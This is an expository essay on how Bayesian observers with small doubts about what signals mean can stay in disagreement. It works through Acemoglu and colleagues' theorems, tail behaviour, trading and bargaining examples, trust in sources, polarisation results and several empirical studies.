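By Theorem 2, a harmful doubt exists near every standard model, but this does not imply that every small doubt is harmful, or that a typical one is. Whether a doubt is harmful depends on the view Omar falls back on when the frequency is not the one he expected, and he could assign the same small probability to any of several fallback views.

In the main example, a surprised Omar treats the signals as worthless. The 2006 working paper contains a harsher case, in which a surprised observer suspects that the signals mislead. Outside his bands, Omar assigns density ε to frequencies at which most signals contradict the state and only ε² to frequencies at which most signals match it. At 0.75 his density is then 0.0001 under A and 0.01 under B, so a majority of a-signals cuts the odds of A relative to B by a factor of 100. Swapping the two small densities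 gives a milder case, in which he still thinks that most signals match the state but accepts that he was wrong about how many. The table shows Omar's final belief, starting from a prior of 1/3, when the signals arrive at the frequency that Clara expects under A.

| Omar's fallback view | Posterior for A if ε = 0.01 | Posterior for A if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The signals are worthless | 0.333 | 0.333 |
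| The signals mislead | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| The signals still usually match the state | 0.980 | 0.998 |

Clara ends up almost certain of A in every row. If Omar suspects that the signals mislead, the gap between his belief and Clara's approaches 1, the largest possible disagreement, as the doubt shrinks. If the amount of doubt is the same but he thinks the signals still usually match the state, the gap approaches 0, as the standard model would suggest.

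Danenberg observes that the 2016 article is about the size of disagreement, not its direction. The table shows why the two are separate. Omar's view doesn't change if he thinks the signals are worthless, but it moves away from Clara's if he thinks they mislead.

The milder fallback is often more sensible. An analyst who expected 77% of company surveys to report large gains would hardly decide that the surveys were worthless if 75% did. The main example relies on this implausible jump, and Acemoglu and colleagues point out in the working paper that the example relies on a likelihood ratio that does not move steadily in one direction as the frequency rises. Omar is sure of A at 0.77 but not at 0.75 or 0.79. If a higher share of a-signals always counted at least as strongly for A, at least one of the two observers would expect agreement. Here that would be Omar, because he expects 0.77 under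 A, which is above the 0.75 that already convinces Clara, and 0.23 under B, which is below her 0.25. The 2016 article shows that agreement can still fail under this restriction, but each observer then expects it to fail in only one of the two states.

Theorem 2 therefore means that anyone who argues that people will agree because they are nearly sure how to read the evidence also needs a premise about how they would read evidence that surprised them. Whether that premise is reasonable depends largely on the tails of the densities, meaning how the observers spread probability over frequencies far from the expected one. Even when a small doubt does lead to disagreement, the gap between the observers' beliefs may take a long time to appear.

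### Waiting to buy an asset

Expecting lasting disagreement can change what people do before any evidence arrives. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with an asset that pays 1 if the state is A and 0 if it is B. Omar owns the asset, and Clara, who is more optimistic, can offer to buy it now or after both have seen the unlimited signals. Omar accepts if her price is at least what the asset is worth to him at the time.

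With priors of 2/3 and 1/3, Clara can buy today for 1/3 and expects to gain 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In the standard model she would buy immediately, because she knows that the signals will bring them to the same valuation, either 0 or 1, and she would then gain nothing by buying.

With the small doubt of the main example, waiting is better. Clara gives A a probability of 2/3. If the state is A, she expects the signals to convince her that the asset will pay 1 while Omar still values it at 1/3, so she can buy it for 1/3 and gain 2/3. If the state is B, she expects to learn this and not buy. Her expected gain from waiting is about 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is more than the 1/3 she expects to gain by buying today, so they don't trade today. The advantage of waiting is Omar's prior for A times Clara's prior for B, here 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and it is positive as long as neither is certain of the state.

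Omar expects the reverse, that the signals will convince him but not change Clara's mind. He loses nothing by waiting, because Clara never pays more than the asset is worth to him anyway. Both are therefore willing to wait, each expecting the evidence to convince only themselves.

The working paper shows that Clara waits exactly when the initial gap between her valuation and Omar's is smaller than the gain she expects from buying later, counting only the cases in which she ends up valuing the asset more than he does. It also shows that delay requires Clara and Omar to read the signals differently. Suppose they had priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and shared the densities 0.5 + p and 1.5 − p from the earlier table, under which the sceptic and the believer stay far apart for ever. Clara would expect the signals to raise Omar's valuation from 0.1 to about 0.127 on average. She would still value the asset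 more than he did at every frequency, so she would end up buying it anyway. Waiting would only raise the price she expects to pay, so she would buy today. Lasting disagreement alone therefore does not delay trade, because Clara waits only if she expects to learn more from the signals than Omar will.

### Bargaining and cooperation

The same expectation can have the opposite effect on a negotiation, where people often hold out because they hope to persuade the other side. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) analyses negotiators who overestimate their own bargaining power but learn about it as they go. If learning is slow enough, they settle at once. Otherwise they wait until a certain date, which can be very late if they are patient. *Bargaining with Optimism* explains that they delay because each side hopes the other will learn and accept reasonable terms. As learning slows, waiting stops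 being worthwhile and they reach a deal.

Acemoglu and colleagues add doubt about the signals to a simple version of this. Suppose Clara and Omar are dividing a dollar, and Omar can instead take an alternative worth either 20 or 80 cents. He thinks it is worth 60 cents on average, and she thinks 40. Clara makes the offers, and must offer him what he believes his alternative is worth. Waiting for the signals costs her 5 cents. In the standard model, she waits because she expects the signals to reveal the true value to both of them, which would reduce his demand to 40 cents on average. If they doubt the signals as in the main example, she expects him to ignore them and keep asking for 60 cents, so she has nothing to gain by waiting and they settle immediately.

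Small doubts can even make information harmful to people with identical interests. In another example from the working paper, two partners each choose one of two projects. If both choose the first project, each earns 2 in state A and nothing in state B. If both choose the second, each earns nothing in state A and 1 in state B. If they choose differently, each earns 1/2 in either state. Both give A a probability of 2/3.

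Without further information, both choose the first project and expect to earn 4/3. In the standard model, waiting for unlimited signals would raise their expected earnings to 5/3, because they would then always choose the right project together. But suppose they expect slightly different frequencies, and each falls back on the view that the signals mislead. Each partner then expects to learn the true state while the other becomes sure of the opposite. They would choose different projects and earn 1/2 each, so both would rather choose before the signals arrive.

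## Which doubts have this effect, and how long agreement lasts first

Theorem 2 guarantees that some arbitrarily small doubt destroys agreement near every standard model. Whether a real dispute is at risk depends on which small doubts do this and how many signals arrive before agreement fails. Four other theorems in the 2016 article address these questions.

### When more a-signals never count against A

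The main example relies on Omar, oddly, being sure of A when the share of a-signals is 0.77 but not when it is 0.79. In Theorem 3, Acemoglu and colleagues rule out such reversals by requiring that a higher share of a-signals never lower an observer's probability of A. Agreement can still fail, whatever the observers' priors, but the failure is weaker.

In the proof, one observer expects slightly more a-signals than the other in both states. Suppose Omar expects a frequency of 0.77 under A and 0.25 under B, while Clara expects 0.75 and 0.23. As before, each puts about 99% of the probability in a band of width 0.01 around the expected value. The remaining 1% or so is distributed in a way that rules out reversals. An observer multiplies the odds of A by about 10,000 if the frequency is inside or above their own band for A, and divides them by about 10,000 if it is inside or below their band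 for B. If it falls between the two bands, they keep their prior.

| Long-run frequency of a | Who expects it | Clara's posterior for A | Omar's posterior for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Omar, under A | 0.99995 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 |
| 0.75 | Clara, under A | 0.99995 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | Omar, under B | 0.667 | 0.00005 | 0.667 |
| 0.23 | Clara, under B | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |

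Clara expects a lasting gap only if the state is A, and Omar expects one only if it is B. Each gives that state a probability of 2/3, so each expects a gap of about 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, compared with 5/9 in the main example. The expected gap still doesn't shrink as the doubt shrinks, but neither observer is nearly certain anymore that they will disagree.

The example no longer has a reversal, but Omar's belief now jumps. He ignores the signals completely if 76% of them are a, and is almost certain of A if 77% are. Real people rarely change their minds so abruptly, so it matters whether disagreement also survives a kind of doubt that lets beliefs change more gradually.

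### Doubt that settles down smoothly

Rounding off the edges of the bands would not help, because a continuous curve that rises steeply enough has nearly the same effect as a jump. The result depends on how an observer's likelihood ratio behaves as the doubt shrinks.

Under the doubts used to prove Theorem 2, the ratio at any fixed frequency eventually settles at 1, because the bands narrow and slide past it. But at every stage the ratio is in the thousands or more within some band, and the observer expects the frequency to land there. The ratio therefore converges at each frequency but does not converge uniformly, which would require the largest distance between the ratio and its limit, anywhere in a neighbourhood, to shrink to zero.

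Theorem 4 assumes uniform convergence around the frequencies each observer expects, and gives the exact condition for agreement to be robust. It depends on the ratio of Omar's density for B to his density for A, at the frequency Clara expects under A. If this ratio approaches 0 as the doubt shrinks, the frequency that convinces Clara also convinces Omar. Agreement survives a small doubt if and only if the ratio approaches 0 for every pair of states, and also with the observers' roles reversed. If the ratio stays bounded away from 0 in every case, both observers become almost certain of a lasting gap.

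Acemoglu and colleagues stress that this limiting ratio has no connection to the ratio in the standard model. Omar's example showed this, since he responded differently to a frequency of 0.75 with and without doubt. To know whether two nearly certain people will agree, one has to examine their small doubts rather than treat them as zero.

The article also uses an unusual pair of observers to show why uniform convergence is needed. With a doubt of about one in a thousand, one expects a frequency of 0.764 and the other 0.768. Each assigns a high density to frequencies within 0.001 of the expected value, a density of only a millionth to the rest of a zone extending 0.007 to either side, and a density of a thousandth to all other frequencies above one half. If the frequency is 0.75, the observer who expected 0.768 has a density of a thousandth for A and a millionth for B, so this observer's odds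 on A rise a thousandfold. If the frequency is 0.764, both densities are a millionth, and the same observer learns nothing.

So only a wide miss convinces this observer. As the doubt shrinks, the zone of misses too narrow to convince shrinks to nothing, and at any fixed frequency the ratio passes the test of Theorem 4. But the frequency that the other observer expects always lies inside the zone, so the two never agree. It is hard to imagine an analyst who reasons like this, so it makes sense to treat the smooth case as the ordinary one.

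### Thin tails and fat tails

Smooth doubt is simple to describe when every observer's uncertainty has the same shape. Suppose each observer's belief about the share of signals that match the state is an expected share plus noise with that shape and a given scale. Reducing the scale then reduces the doubt without changing its shape.

Let Clara expect 90% of the signals to match the state, and Omar 60%, and suppose the frequency of a turns out to be 0.9. Omar compares two misses. Under A he expected 0.6, so he is off by 0.3. Under B he expected 0.4, so he is off by 0.5. The miss is smaller under A, so he counts the frequency as evidence for A. Its strength depends on how much less probable he considers the larger miss. If f is the shape of the noise and s its scale, then

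Omar's likelihood ratio for A = f(0.3/s) / f(0.5/s)

As s shrinks, both misses become huge relative to the scale, so only the tail of f matters.

With normal noise and a scale of 0.05, the misses are 6 and 10 standard deviations. The second is about 8 × 10^13 times less probable than the first, so Omar becomes practically certain of A. A smaller scale makes the ratio larger still. With Pareto noise, whose density falls as a power of the distance, the ratio doesn't depend on the scale. If the exponent is 2, it is (0.5/0.3)² = 25/9, or about 2.8, so Omar doesn't become practically certain of A.

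Statisticians call thin tails, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, rapidly varying. The height of a thin tail at twice a given distance, or at any other fixed multiple greater than one, becomes negligible relative to its height at that distance as the distance grows. They call fat tails, such as those of the Pareto and t-distributions, regularly varying, and for these the ratio of the two heights approaches a positive number. By Theorem 4, agreement between observers who expect different frequencies therefore survives small doubts with thin tails but fails under small doubts with fat tails.

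The next table shows Omar's posterior for A, starting from a prior of 0.5, when the frequency is 0.9. In the lower rows, Clara is almost sure of A, so the gap between their posteriors is close to 1 minus Omar's.

| Scale of the doubt | Normal | Exponential | Log-normal | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.769 | 0.735 |
| 0.01 | Over 0.9999 | Over 0.9999 | 0.915 | 0.735 |
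| 0.001 | Over 0.9999 | Over 0.9999 | 0.972 | 0.735 |

The list that closes the published article's discussion of tails mistakenly reverses the two cases, as does a proposition in the 2008 draft. The article's definitions and introduction support the order given here, as does the corollary in the 2006 working paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. The article also puts the log-normal distribution, in which a quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve, in both classes. It is thin-tailed by the article's own definition, but that takes effect slowly. In the table, the log-normal still leaves a gap of about 0.03 at a scale of 0.001.

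For the Pareto distribution, the lasting gap has a formula. Let y be the difference between the shares that the two observers expect, and let x be the sum of those shares minus 1, which is the larger of the two misses. With equal priors and an exponent of α, both observers expect a gap of about

1 / (1 + (x/y)^α)

For expected shares of 0.9 and 0.6, x is 0.5 and y is 0.3. With an exponent of 2, the gap is 1/(1 + 25/9) = 9/34, or about 0.27. For shares of 0.75 and 0.70, x is 0.45 and y is 0.05, and the gap is 1/82, or about 0.01. Fat tails prevent exact agreement in both cases, but the gap in the second case is barely noticeable.

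For the main example's values of 0.75 and 0.77, the formula gives a gap of about 0.0015, whereas the narrow bands in that example produced an expected gap of more than one half. According to the general result in the working paper, when the ratio settles down smoothly, including when expectations are nearly equal, two observers who are almost certain about the signals can end far apart only if they expect substantially different frequencies. The most striking feature of Theorem 2, that people with nearly identical views of the signals can end in serious disagreement, therefore depends on abrupt doubts.

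Fat tails also bring back a mild form of the reversal. A Pareto observer with an exponent of 2, a prior of 0.5 and an expected share of 0.75 is sure of A when 75% of the signals are a-signals, but only 90% sure when all of them are. With normal noise, a higher share of a-signals is always stronger evidence for A.

### Where fat tails come from

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that fat tails often arise from thin tails when people are unsure about their own model. Suppose Omar thinks the frequency is normally distributed around the value he expects, but doesn't know the standard deviation. His overall density is then an average of normal curves of different widths. If he weights all possible widths in a certain standard way, the average is exactly a t-distribution.

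A simplified example with two widths shows why this matters. Omar still expects 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. He gives a probability of 99% to a standard deviation of 0.05 and 1% to one of 0.5. When the frequency turns out to be 0.9, the narrow curve is almost zero under both states, so nearly all of his density comes from the wide one. On the wide curve, 0.9 is only 0.6 standard deviations from the value expected under A and 1 from the value expected under B, so the likelihood ratio for A is about 1.4. Without the 1% doubt it would have been about 8 × 10^13. Omar concludes that his estimate of the width was wrong and learns little about the state. Two widths are not enough for fat tails, because if both shrank far enough, the wide curve would become decisive too. The t-distribution avoids this by including widths of every size.

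Experience with similar sources makes the tails thinner. If Omar had no prior view of the width and estimated it from n comparable sources, his density would be a t-distribution whose tails fall with an exponent of n. For expected shares of 0.9 and 0.6, the formula above then gives a lasting gap of 0.27 after two earlier sources, 0.07 after five and 0.006 after ten. Fat tails are therefore a serious obstacle mainly for new kinds of evidence, because observers have little record of how far such signals differ from what they expected.

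*Learning about informativeness* (2024) studies a related problem, in which people receive private signals and want to find out whether their source is informative at all. In one example, a signal of about 11 lies ten standard deviations from what an informative source would typically produce, but less than four from what an uninformative source with a wider spread would produce, so it strongly suggests that the source is uninformative. If the uninformative source instead has a much narrower spread, the same signal suggests that the source is informative. An extreme signal can therefore be evidence for or against a source's informativeness, depending on which hypothesis has the fatter tails.

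### Agreement in the medium run

These results describe the limit of unlimited signals, while Theorem 5 concerns what happens before that limit. For any tolerance, such as a gap of 0.01, and any length of time, such as a million signals, a small enough doubt guarantees a stretch of that length during which both observers expect a gap smaller than the tolerance. The theorem applies whenever the observers would agree in the standard model, which their views approach as the doubt shrinks. It covers every kind of small doubt, including those that later cause disagreement.

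The proof has two steps. First, in the standard model, the expected gap falls below half the tolerance after some number of signals and stays there. Second, for any fixed number of signals, the expected gap under a small doubt approaches the standard model's as the doubt shrinks to zero. A small enough doubt therefore keeps the two expected gaps within half the tolerance of each other throughout the chosen stretch.

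This is because a few signals give only a rough estimate of the long-run frequency. After 30 signals, nobody can tell a frequency of 0.75 from one of 0.77, so Omar has no reason to question his view and reads the signals much as Clara does. He abandons that view only when a long record reveals such small differences.

The next table follows one case signal by signal. Clara expects 90% of signals to be *a* if A is true, and Omar expects 60%. Each expects the same share of *b* signals if B is true. Their doubt has the same form as in the main example, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the signals are worthless and bands of width 0.001. At every stage, nine in ten of the signals are *a*.

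| Number of signals | Clara's posterior for A | Omar's posterior for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.968 | 0.032 |
| 30 | 0.9999 | 0.822 | 0.178 |
| 40 | 0.9999 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| 50 | 0.9999 | 0.358 | 0.642 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

At first Omar trusts his view, and each a-signal multiplies his odds of A by about 1.5. After 20 signals, an outsider would think the dispute nearly settled. But Omar expected 60% of the signals to be a, and 90% are. The possibility that the signals are worthless, in which case any frequency could occur, explains this better. He initially put the odds against that possibility at a thousand to one, but each signal makes it more likely, and after about 40 signals he finds it more likely than his original view. His belief in A then falls back to where it started.

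Acemoglu and colleagues plot the expected gap for the main example. For any fixed level of doubt, the gap first shrinks, then grows and finally approaches 5/9. When the doubt is about one in a thousand, meaning the observers know the probabilities to the third digit, the gap starts to grow rapidly only after about 30 signals.

That number depends heavily on how far apart the expected frequencies are, which the article does not state for its plot. If Clara expected 0.75 and Omar 0.77, with the same doubt as in the table, their beliefs would still be within 0.01 of each other after 5,000 signals, and Omar would fall back to even odds only after roughly 10,000. The size of the doubt matters much less, because the evidence against Omar's view grows exponentially. In the table's example, a doubt ten times smaller would postpone the breakdown by only about eleven signals.

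The article concludes that a common prior can be a reasonable approximation in the medium run, when people have seen enough signals to learn from but not enough for their beliefs to diverge. This is the relevant period for questions with few signals, such as those about AI progress. Agreement in that period is not evidence that people would still agree after more signals.

### Observers who rule some frequencies out

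Every result since Theorem 1 has assumed full support. Theorem 6 again allows observers to consider some frequencies impossible, and gives the exact condition under which they agree. It assumes that no observer thinks the same frequency possible under two different states. Each observer is then certain of learning the state, as in the standard model, but they may still fail to agree.

Suppose the frequency that occurs is one that Omar had ruled out. He attributes the discrepancy to chance, and asks which of the frequencies he does consider possible would most easily have produced the data by chance. The answer is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, which for an observed frequency ρ and a possible frequency p is

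H(ρ, p) = −ρ ln p − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − p)

The probability of n signals under p is e^(−nH), so with enough data even a small difference in H makes the signals far more probable under one frequency than another. Omar ends up certain of whichever state contains the closest frequency. By Theorem 6, which excludes exact ties, two observers will agree if and only if, for every frequency that one of them considers possible under a state, the closest frequency on the other's list belongs to the same state.

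The article's example shows how this can fail. Clara thinks that at least 75% of the signals will match the state, whichever it is. Omar thinks the same about A, but is certain that under B at least 99.9% of the signals would be b. Then 20% of the signals turn out to be a and 80% b. Clara considered this possible under B and impossible under A, so she becomes certain of B. Omar had ruled it out under both states. Of the frequencies of a that he considered possible, the closest under A is 0.75, with a cross-entropy of 1.17, and the closest under B is 0.001, with 1.38. He becomes certain of A because its cross-entropy is lower.

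This is because Omar thinks each signal has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an a-signal under B. For him, twenty a-signals in a hundred are about two billion times less probable under B than under A, where 75 were expected. In this example the two are sure to agree only if Omar's minimum share of b-signals under B is below about 98.8%. Above that, Clara gives a positive probability to the two of them becoming certain of different states.

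Agreement is guaranteed when the observers have common support, meaning that for each state they consider the same frequencies possible. Any frequency that Clara thinks possible under A is then also possible under A for Omar, and impossible for him under every other state. They can still assign different probabilities to those frequencies, so one may think 0.76 likely and the other 0.95. In the 2008 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues show that, with two states and two signals, agreement also holds if each observer is certain that most signals match the state and considers the same shares of matching signals possible under A as under B. The shares that the two observers consider possible can differ from each other, since both will conclude in favour of A whenever most signals are a.

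Both conditions depend on giving some frequencies a probability of exactly zero. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this assumption justified only if people would respond to the evidence in the same way when the probability was merely small. With thin-tailed doubts, their responses would be nearly the same. With fat-tailed doubts, an observer who thinks a frequency very improbable can end up with a different belief from one who thinks it impossible, however small the probability.

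## Judging the evidence and its source at the same time

When people encounter a disputed signal, they ask whether they can trust whoever reported it. They seldom think of the signal as a long-run frequency with an uncertain value. A reader who hears that AI is greatly speeding up its own development has to judge the claim and the speaker together. Her opinion of the speaker affects how much the claim changes her beliefs, and her existing beliefs about AI affect how honest the speaker seems.

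### An insider who might always say yes

Suppose an insider at an AI company announces every month whether AI development is accelerating (state A) or not (state B). A truthful insider says yes in A and no in B, while the other possible kind always says yes. Two observers, Nadia and Tom, don't know which kind they are hearing. Nadia's prior for A is 0.5, and her trust, meaning her probability that the insider is truthful, is 0.8. Tom's prior is 0.2 and his trust is 0.3. Both believe the insider's honesty is independent of the state. The insider's first statement is yes.

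| State and insider | Probability of a yes | Nadia before | Nadia after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, truthful | 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| A, always yes | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| B, truthful | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B, always yes | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The statement eliminates the third row, and each observer scales up the other three until they add up to 1. Adding the two rows for A gives Nadia a posterior of 0.83 and Tom one of 0.26. A yes is certain under A, and under B it has a probability of 1 minus the observer's trust, so

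posterior odds of A = prior odds × 1 / (1 − trust)

Nadia's odds rise by a factor of 5 and Tom's by a factor of about 1.4.

In each of the three remaining rows, the insider was certain to say yes again, so a second yes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves Nadia at 0.83 and Tom at 0.26. The same is true of the next million. Both are now sure they will never hear a no, so they make the same prediction about every future statement, and identification fails as in the earlier examples.

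The first yes also lowers their trust in the insider, from 0.8 to 0.67 for Nadia and from 0.3 to 0.08 for Tom. An insider who always says yes would have said it in either state, while a truthful one would have said it only in state A. The less probable an observer thought A was, the more the yes lowers their trust. If two people both began with a trust of 0.8, but one had a prior of 0.9 for A and the other 0.1, the same yes would lower their trust to 0.78 and 0.29 respectively. Both would have applied the same rule to the same statement, though an onlooker might conclude that the second person distrusts the insider out of prejudice.

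This stalemate depends on the assumption that a truthful insider never errs. Suppose instead that a truthful insider is right only three times in four, and that every statement is still a yes.

| Statements, all yes | Nadia's probability of A | Nadia's trust | Tom's probability of A | Tom's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
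| 5 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

Nadia is most confident of A after two statements. After that, she learns more about the insider than about AI from the unbroken run, because an honest but fallible insider would have said no by now. By the twentieth statement, both observers agree completely about the insider but have returned to their priors about the state, so they disagree about it exactly as much as they did at the start.

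### When a group finds out that its source is empty

*Learning about informativeness* rules out the first kind of insider by assuming that an uninformative source can't produce exactly the same pattern of signals as an informative source does under one of the states. Anyone who saw enough signals would then learn which kind of source it was, as Nadia and Tom do in the second table. The paper studies someone who sees only what other people do after receiving the signals, such as a regulator who watches investors trade but doesn't know what they have heard.

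People arrive one at a time and guess which of two equally probable states holds. Each sees all the earlier guesses and receives one private signal, and all the signals come from the same source. If the source is informative, the signals are normally distributed with a variance of 1 around +1 in one state and around −1 in the other. If it is empty, they are normally distributed around 0 in both. Whether the regulator ever discovers that a source is empty depends on the variance of the source's signals. If the variance is above 1, people occasionally receive signals extreme enough to make them go against the crowd, so the guesses never settle and the regulator concludes that the source is empty. If it is below 1, such signals are too rare. The crowd can then settle on a guess, possibly the wrong one, and the regulator can't tell this from a crowd that has learned something.

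In this model, unending disagreement shows that the source is uninformative, but a consensus can form even when the source is uninformative. When the source is informative and the tails are thin, everyone eventually guesses correctly but never becomes sure of being right. The result also requires the two states to be equally probable at the start. If one is more probable, people who come to doubt the source fall back on that state and stop responding to their signals, and the regulator never learns what kind of source it was.

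Everyone in this model interprets a given signal the same way. Learning fails because guesses carry less information than the signals they are based on. Nadia and Tom, by contrast, hear everything the insider says.

### What a public signal can drive apart

Nadia and Tom never agree, but the insider's answers don't push them in opposite directions. The first yes makes both more confident in A and less trusting of the insider. If truthful insiders can err, a long run of yeses later brings both back to their priors for A. Polarisation requires more than lasting disagreement, because the person who began higher must go up and the person who began lower must go down. In 2013 Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved that a public signal can't polarise two Bayesians who agree on its likelihoods, provided that the question has a single dimension and that polarisation means a shift of each person's whole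 distribution of beliefs.

Danenberg asks what happens when there are several questions at once. The answer changes if the alternative to a truthful insider is a contrarian, who always says the opposite of the truth. A yes then means that the state is A and the insider is truthful, or that the state is B and the insider is a contrarian. Suppose Nadia starts with a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.8 that the insider is truthful, while Tom starts with 0.4 and 0.3. Nadia gave the two remaining possibilities probabilities of 0.48 and 0.08 before the yes, so she ends at 0.86 for both A and the insider's truthfulness. Tom gave them 0.12 and 0.42, so he ends at 0.22 for both. They now disagree more on both questions, and further statements will not bring them closer.

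Danenberg proves that, with two yes-or-no questions, this is essentially the only kind of public signal that can permanently drive people apart on both. It links the questions without answering either. When the questions have more than two possible answers, the signal must leave the highest and lowest answers open on every question, must not consistently favour high answers or consistently favour low ones, and must not pair high answers on one question with low answers on the other.

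Tom has become more doubtful of A and more doubtful of the insider, but his probability that A holds *and* the insider is truthful has risen from 0.12 to 0.22. Danenberg shows that rational observers can polarise on such combined claims after one signal but can't stay polarised on them, and that under the strictest definition they can't polarise at all. Survey questions usually cover one issue at a time, so they measure the kind of polarisation that Bayesian learning permits. If surveys of combined claims showed the two sides moving steadily apart, it would be much harder to defend rational learning as the explanation.

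### Trusting whoever agrees with you

Nadia and Tom begin with different amounts of trust, and the example doesn't explain why. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) offer an explanation in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. They cite a Pew survey in which 75% of conservative Republicans said they trusted news from Fox News, while 77% of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it. In their model, people face a new question in each period and never learn the true answer, so they can't check how often a source has been right. They can judge it only by their own reasoning, which they know is unreliable but are certain is not slanted. They therefore trust a source more the more often it agrees with them.

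An invented case shows how much damage a slight slant can do. Measure accuracy as a correlation with the truth, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfection, and let a reader's own reasoning have an accuracy of only 0.1. A neutral newspaper with an accuracy of 0.7 will agree with her conclusions at a correlation of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. She divides this by 0.1 and correctly infers 0.7. But suppose her reasoning also leans a little towards her party's answer, with a correlation of 0.05. A partisan newspaper has an accuracy of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 with the party's answer. Its agreement with her is

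0.1 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.075

and she infers an accuracy of 0.75. She now trusts the partisan paper more than the better one. (The arithmetic assumes that she doesn't know which answer suits which party.) Her slant is tiny, but so is the agreement she would have with even a perfect source, and that makes small differences in agreement look important.

Gentzkow and colleagues find that reading a wider range of sources may not help and can make matters worse. If everyone reads the same unbiased source, their disagreements are generally small even when the readers are slanted. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, which Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish from their own, observers are fully rational and differ only in their priors. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, each reader is wrongly certain that her own judgement is not slanted, but otherwise applies Bayes' rule correctly. The result still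 holds if she admits that she may be slanted, as long as she considers only small slants possible.

### Two laboratory tests

Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, removed any doubt about what the signals meant and still produced disagreement. The experimenters chose one of four urns, and 48 undergraduates, in groups of six, bet on whether it belonged to Group 1 or Group 2. Each urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of black and white balls, with three balls of one color for every ball of the other. Group 1 contained the urn with mostly green and mostly white balls and the urn with mostly red and mostly black balls. Group 2 contained the other two. The students knew how the urns were filled and grouped.

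Each student first saw one private draw from the red and green compartment, which by itself gives no information about the group. Then everyone watched 14 public draws. In half of the rounds, all of these came from the black and white compartment. If they were mostly white, theory predicted that a student whose private ball was green would put the probability of Group 1 close to 0.75, and a student whose ball was red would put it close to 0.25. The more public draws they see, the nearer they get to those figures, so the shared evidence increases their disagreement even though they agree completely about what it shows. When the public draws came from both compartments, theory predicted that the disagreement would fade. The bets roughly followed both predictions.

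The experimenters then showed the students the total of everyone's bets so far and let them bet once more. In principle the students could have learned enough about the private draws from these totals to end all disagreement, but some remained in 9 of the 24 rounds. On average, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's. Much of this imbalance came from the one in five students who had made a mistake on their first bet by favouring a group without reason. They gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of other people's. Among the students who began correctly, the difference in weight was not statistically significant.

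The students should have given more weight to each other's bets, since the majority backed the right group in 21 of the 24 rounds. Some students disregarded other people's opinions, as Clara and Omar did, but here that was a mistake because the students had a common prior and equally good information.

The second experiment used evidence with no agreed meaning. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, recruited 608 people online and asked them whether human activity causes rising temperatures and whether the death penalty deters murder. Participants answered on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read six short summaries of real research on each topic, rated what each summary showed, and answered the question again. Earlier readers had rated two of the six as strongly in favour, two as strongly against and two as in the middle.

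People's prior beliefs affected their ratings on both topics. A one-point difference in prior belief was associated with a difference of 0.05 to 0.13 points in how a person rated a summary, so two people at opposite ends of the scale would rate it roughly one to two points apart. This is much smaller than the gap of almost nine points between the average ratings of the summaries for and against human-caused warming, so most readers could tell which way a study pointed.

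The better-known result, that over half of the participants polarised, depends on how polarisation is measured. The summaries were close to neutral on average, so Fryer and colleagues counted anyone whose final answer was further from zero than their first. By that measure, 22.9% polarised on climate, 31.3% on the death penalty and 45.6% on at least one of the two. The share who polarised on at least one topic rises to 55.1% when distance is measured from the group's average final belief instead. Both measures would also count some people whose answers merely fluctuated from one minute to the next. Across the whole group, the spread of beliefs grew significantly on climate but not on the death penalty.

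Fryer and colleagues propose that such behaviour comes from forgetting that a signal was ambiguous. People read an ambiguous signal as favouring whatever they already think more probable, which is a sensible guess if they have to act at once, but afterwards they remember only that reading. Suppose clear signals match the state two times in three, so that each one doubles or halves the odds, and two people with priors of 0.75 and 0.25 for A see three a-signals, one b-signal and three ambiguous ones. If they ignored the ambiguous signals, as they should in the long run, they would reach 0.92 and 0.57. If they forget the ambiguity, they reach 0.99 and 0.14 when the signals arrive in the order that Fryer and colleagues use. With enough ambiguous signals, the two can become certain of opposite answers however many clear signals they see, which can't happen to rational observers who know the likelihoods.

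### Investors reading the same earnings news

Financial markets offer evidence on a far larger scale, from people with money at stake. When a company announces its earnings, every investor sees the same figure at about the same time. If they all interpret it the same way, an announcement that hardly moves the share price should not cause much trading. If some think the figure is good news and others bad, they will trade heavily with each other and the price may barely change.

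Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, found the second pattern. The relation between trading volume and share returns around public announcements did not fit the assumption that investors interpret the news identically, but it did fit a model they built in which interpretations differ. The assumption also seemed to fail when they tested it on brokerage analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts after announcements. Identical interpretations rule out some revisions. If two analysts expect earnings of $2 and $3 a share and both think the announcement points to the same figure, the lower forecaster can't cut her forecast while the higher one raises his, because no figure is both below $2 and above $3.

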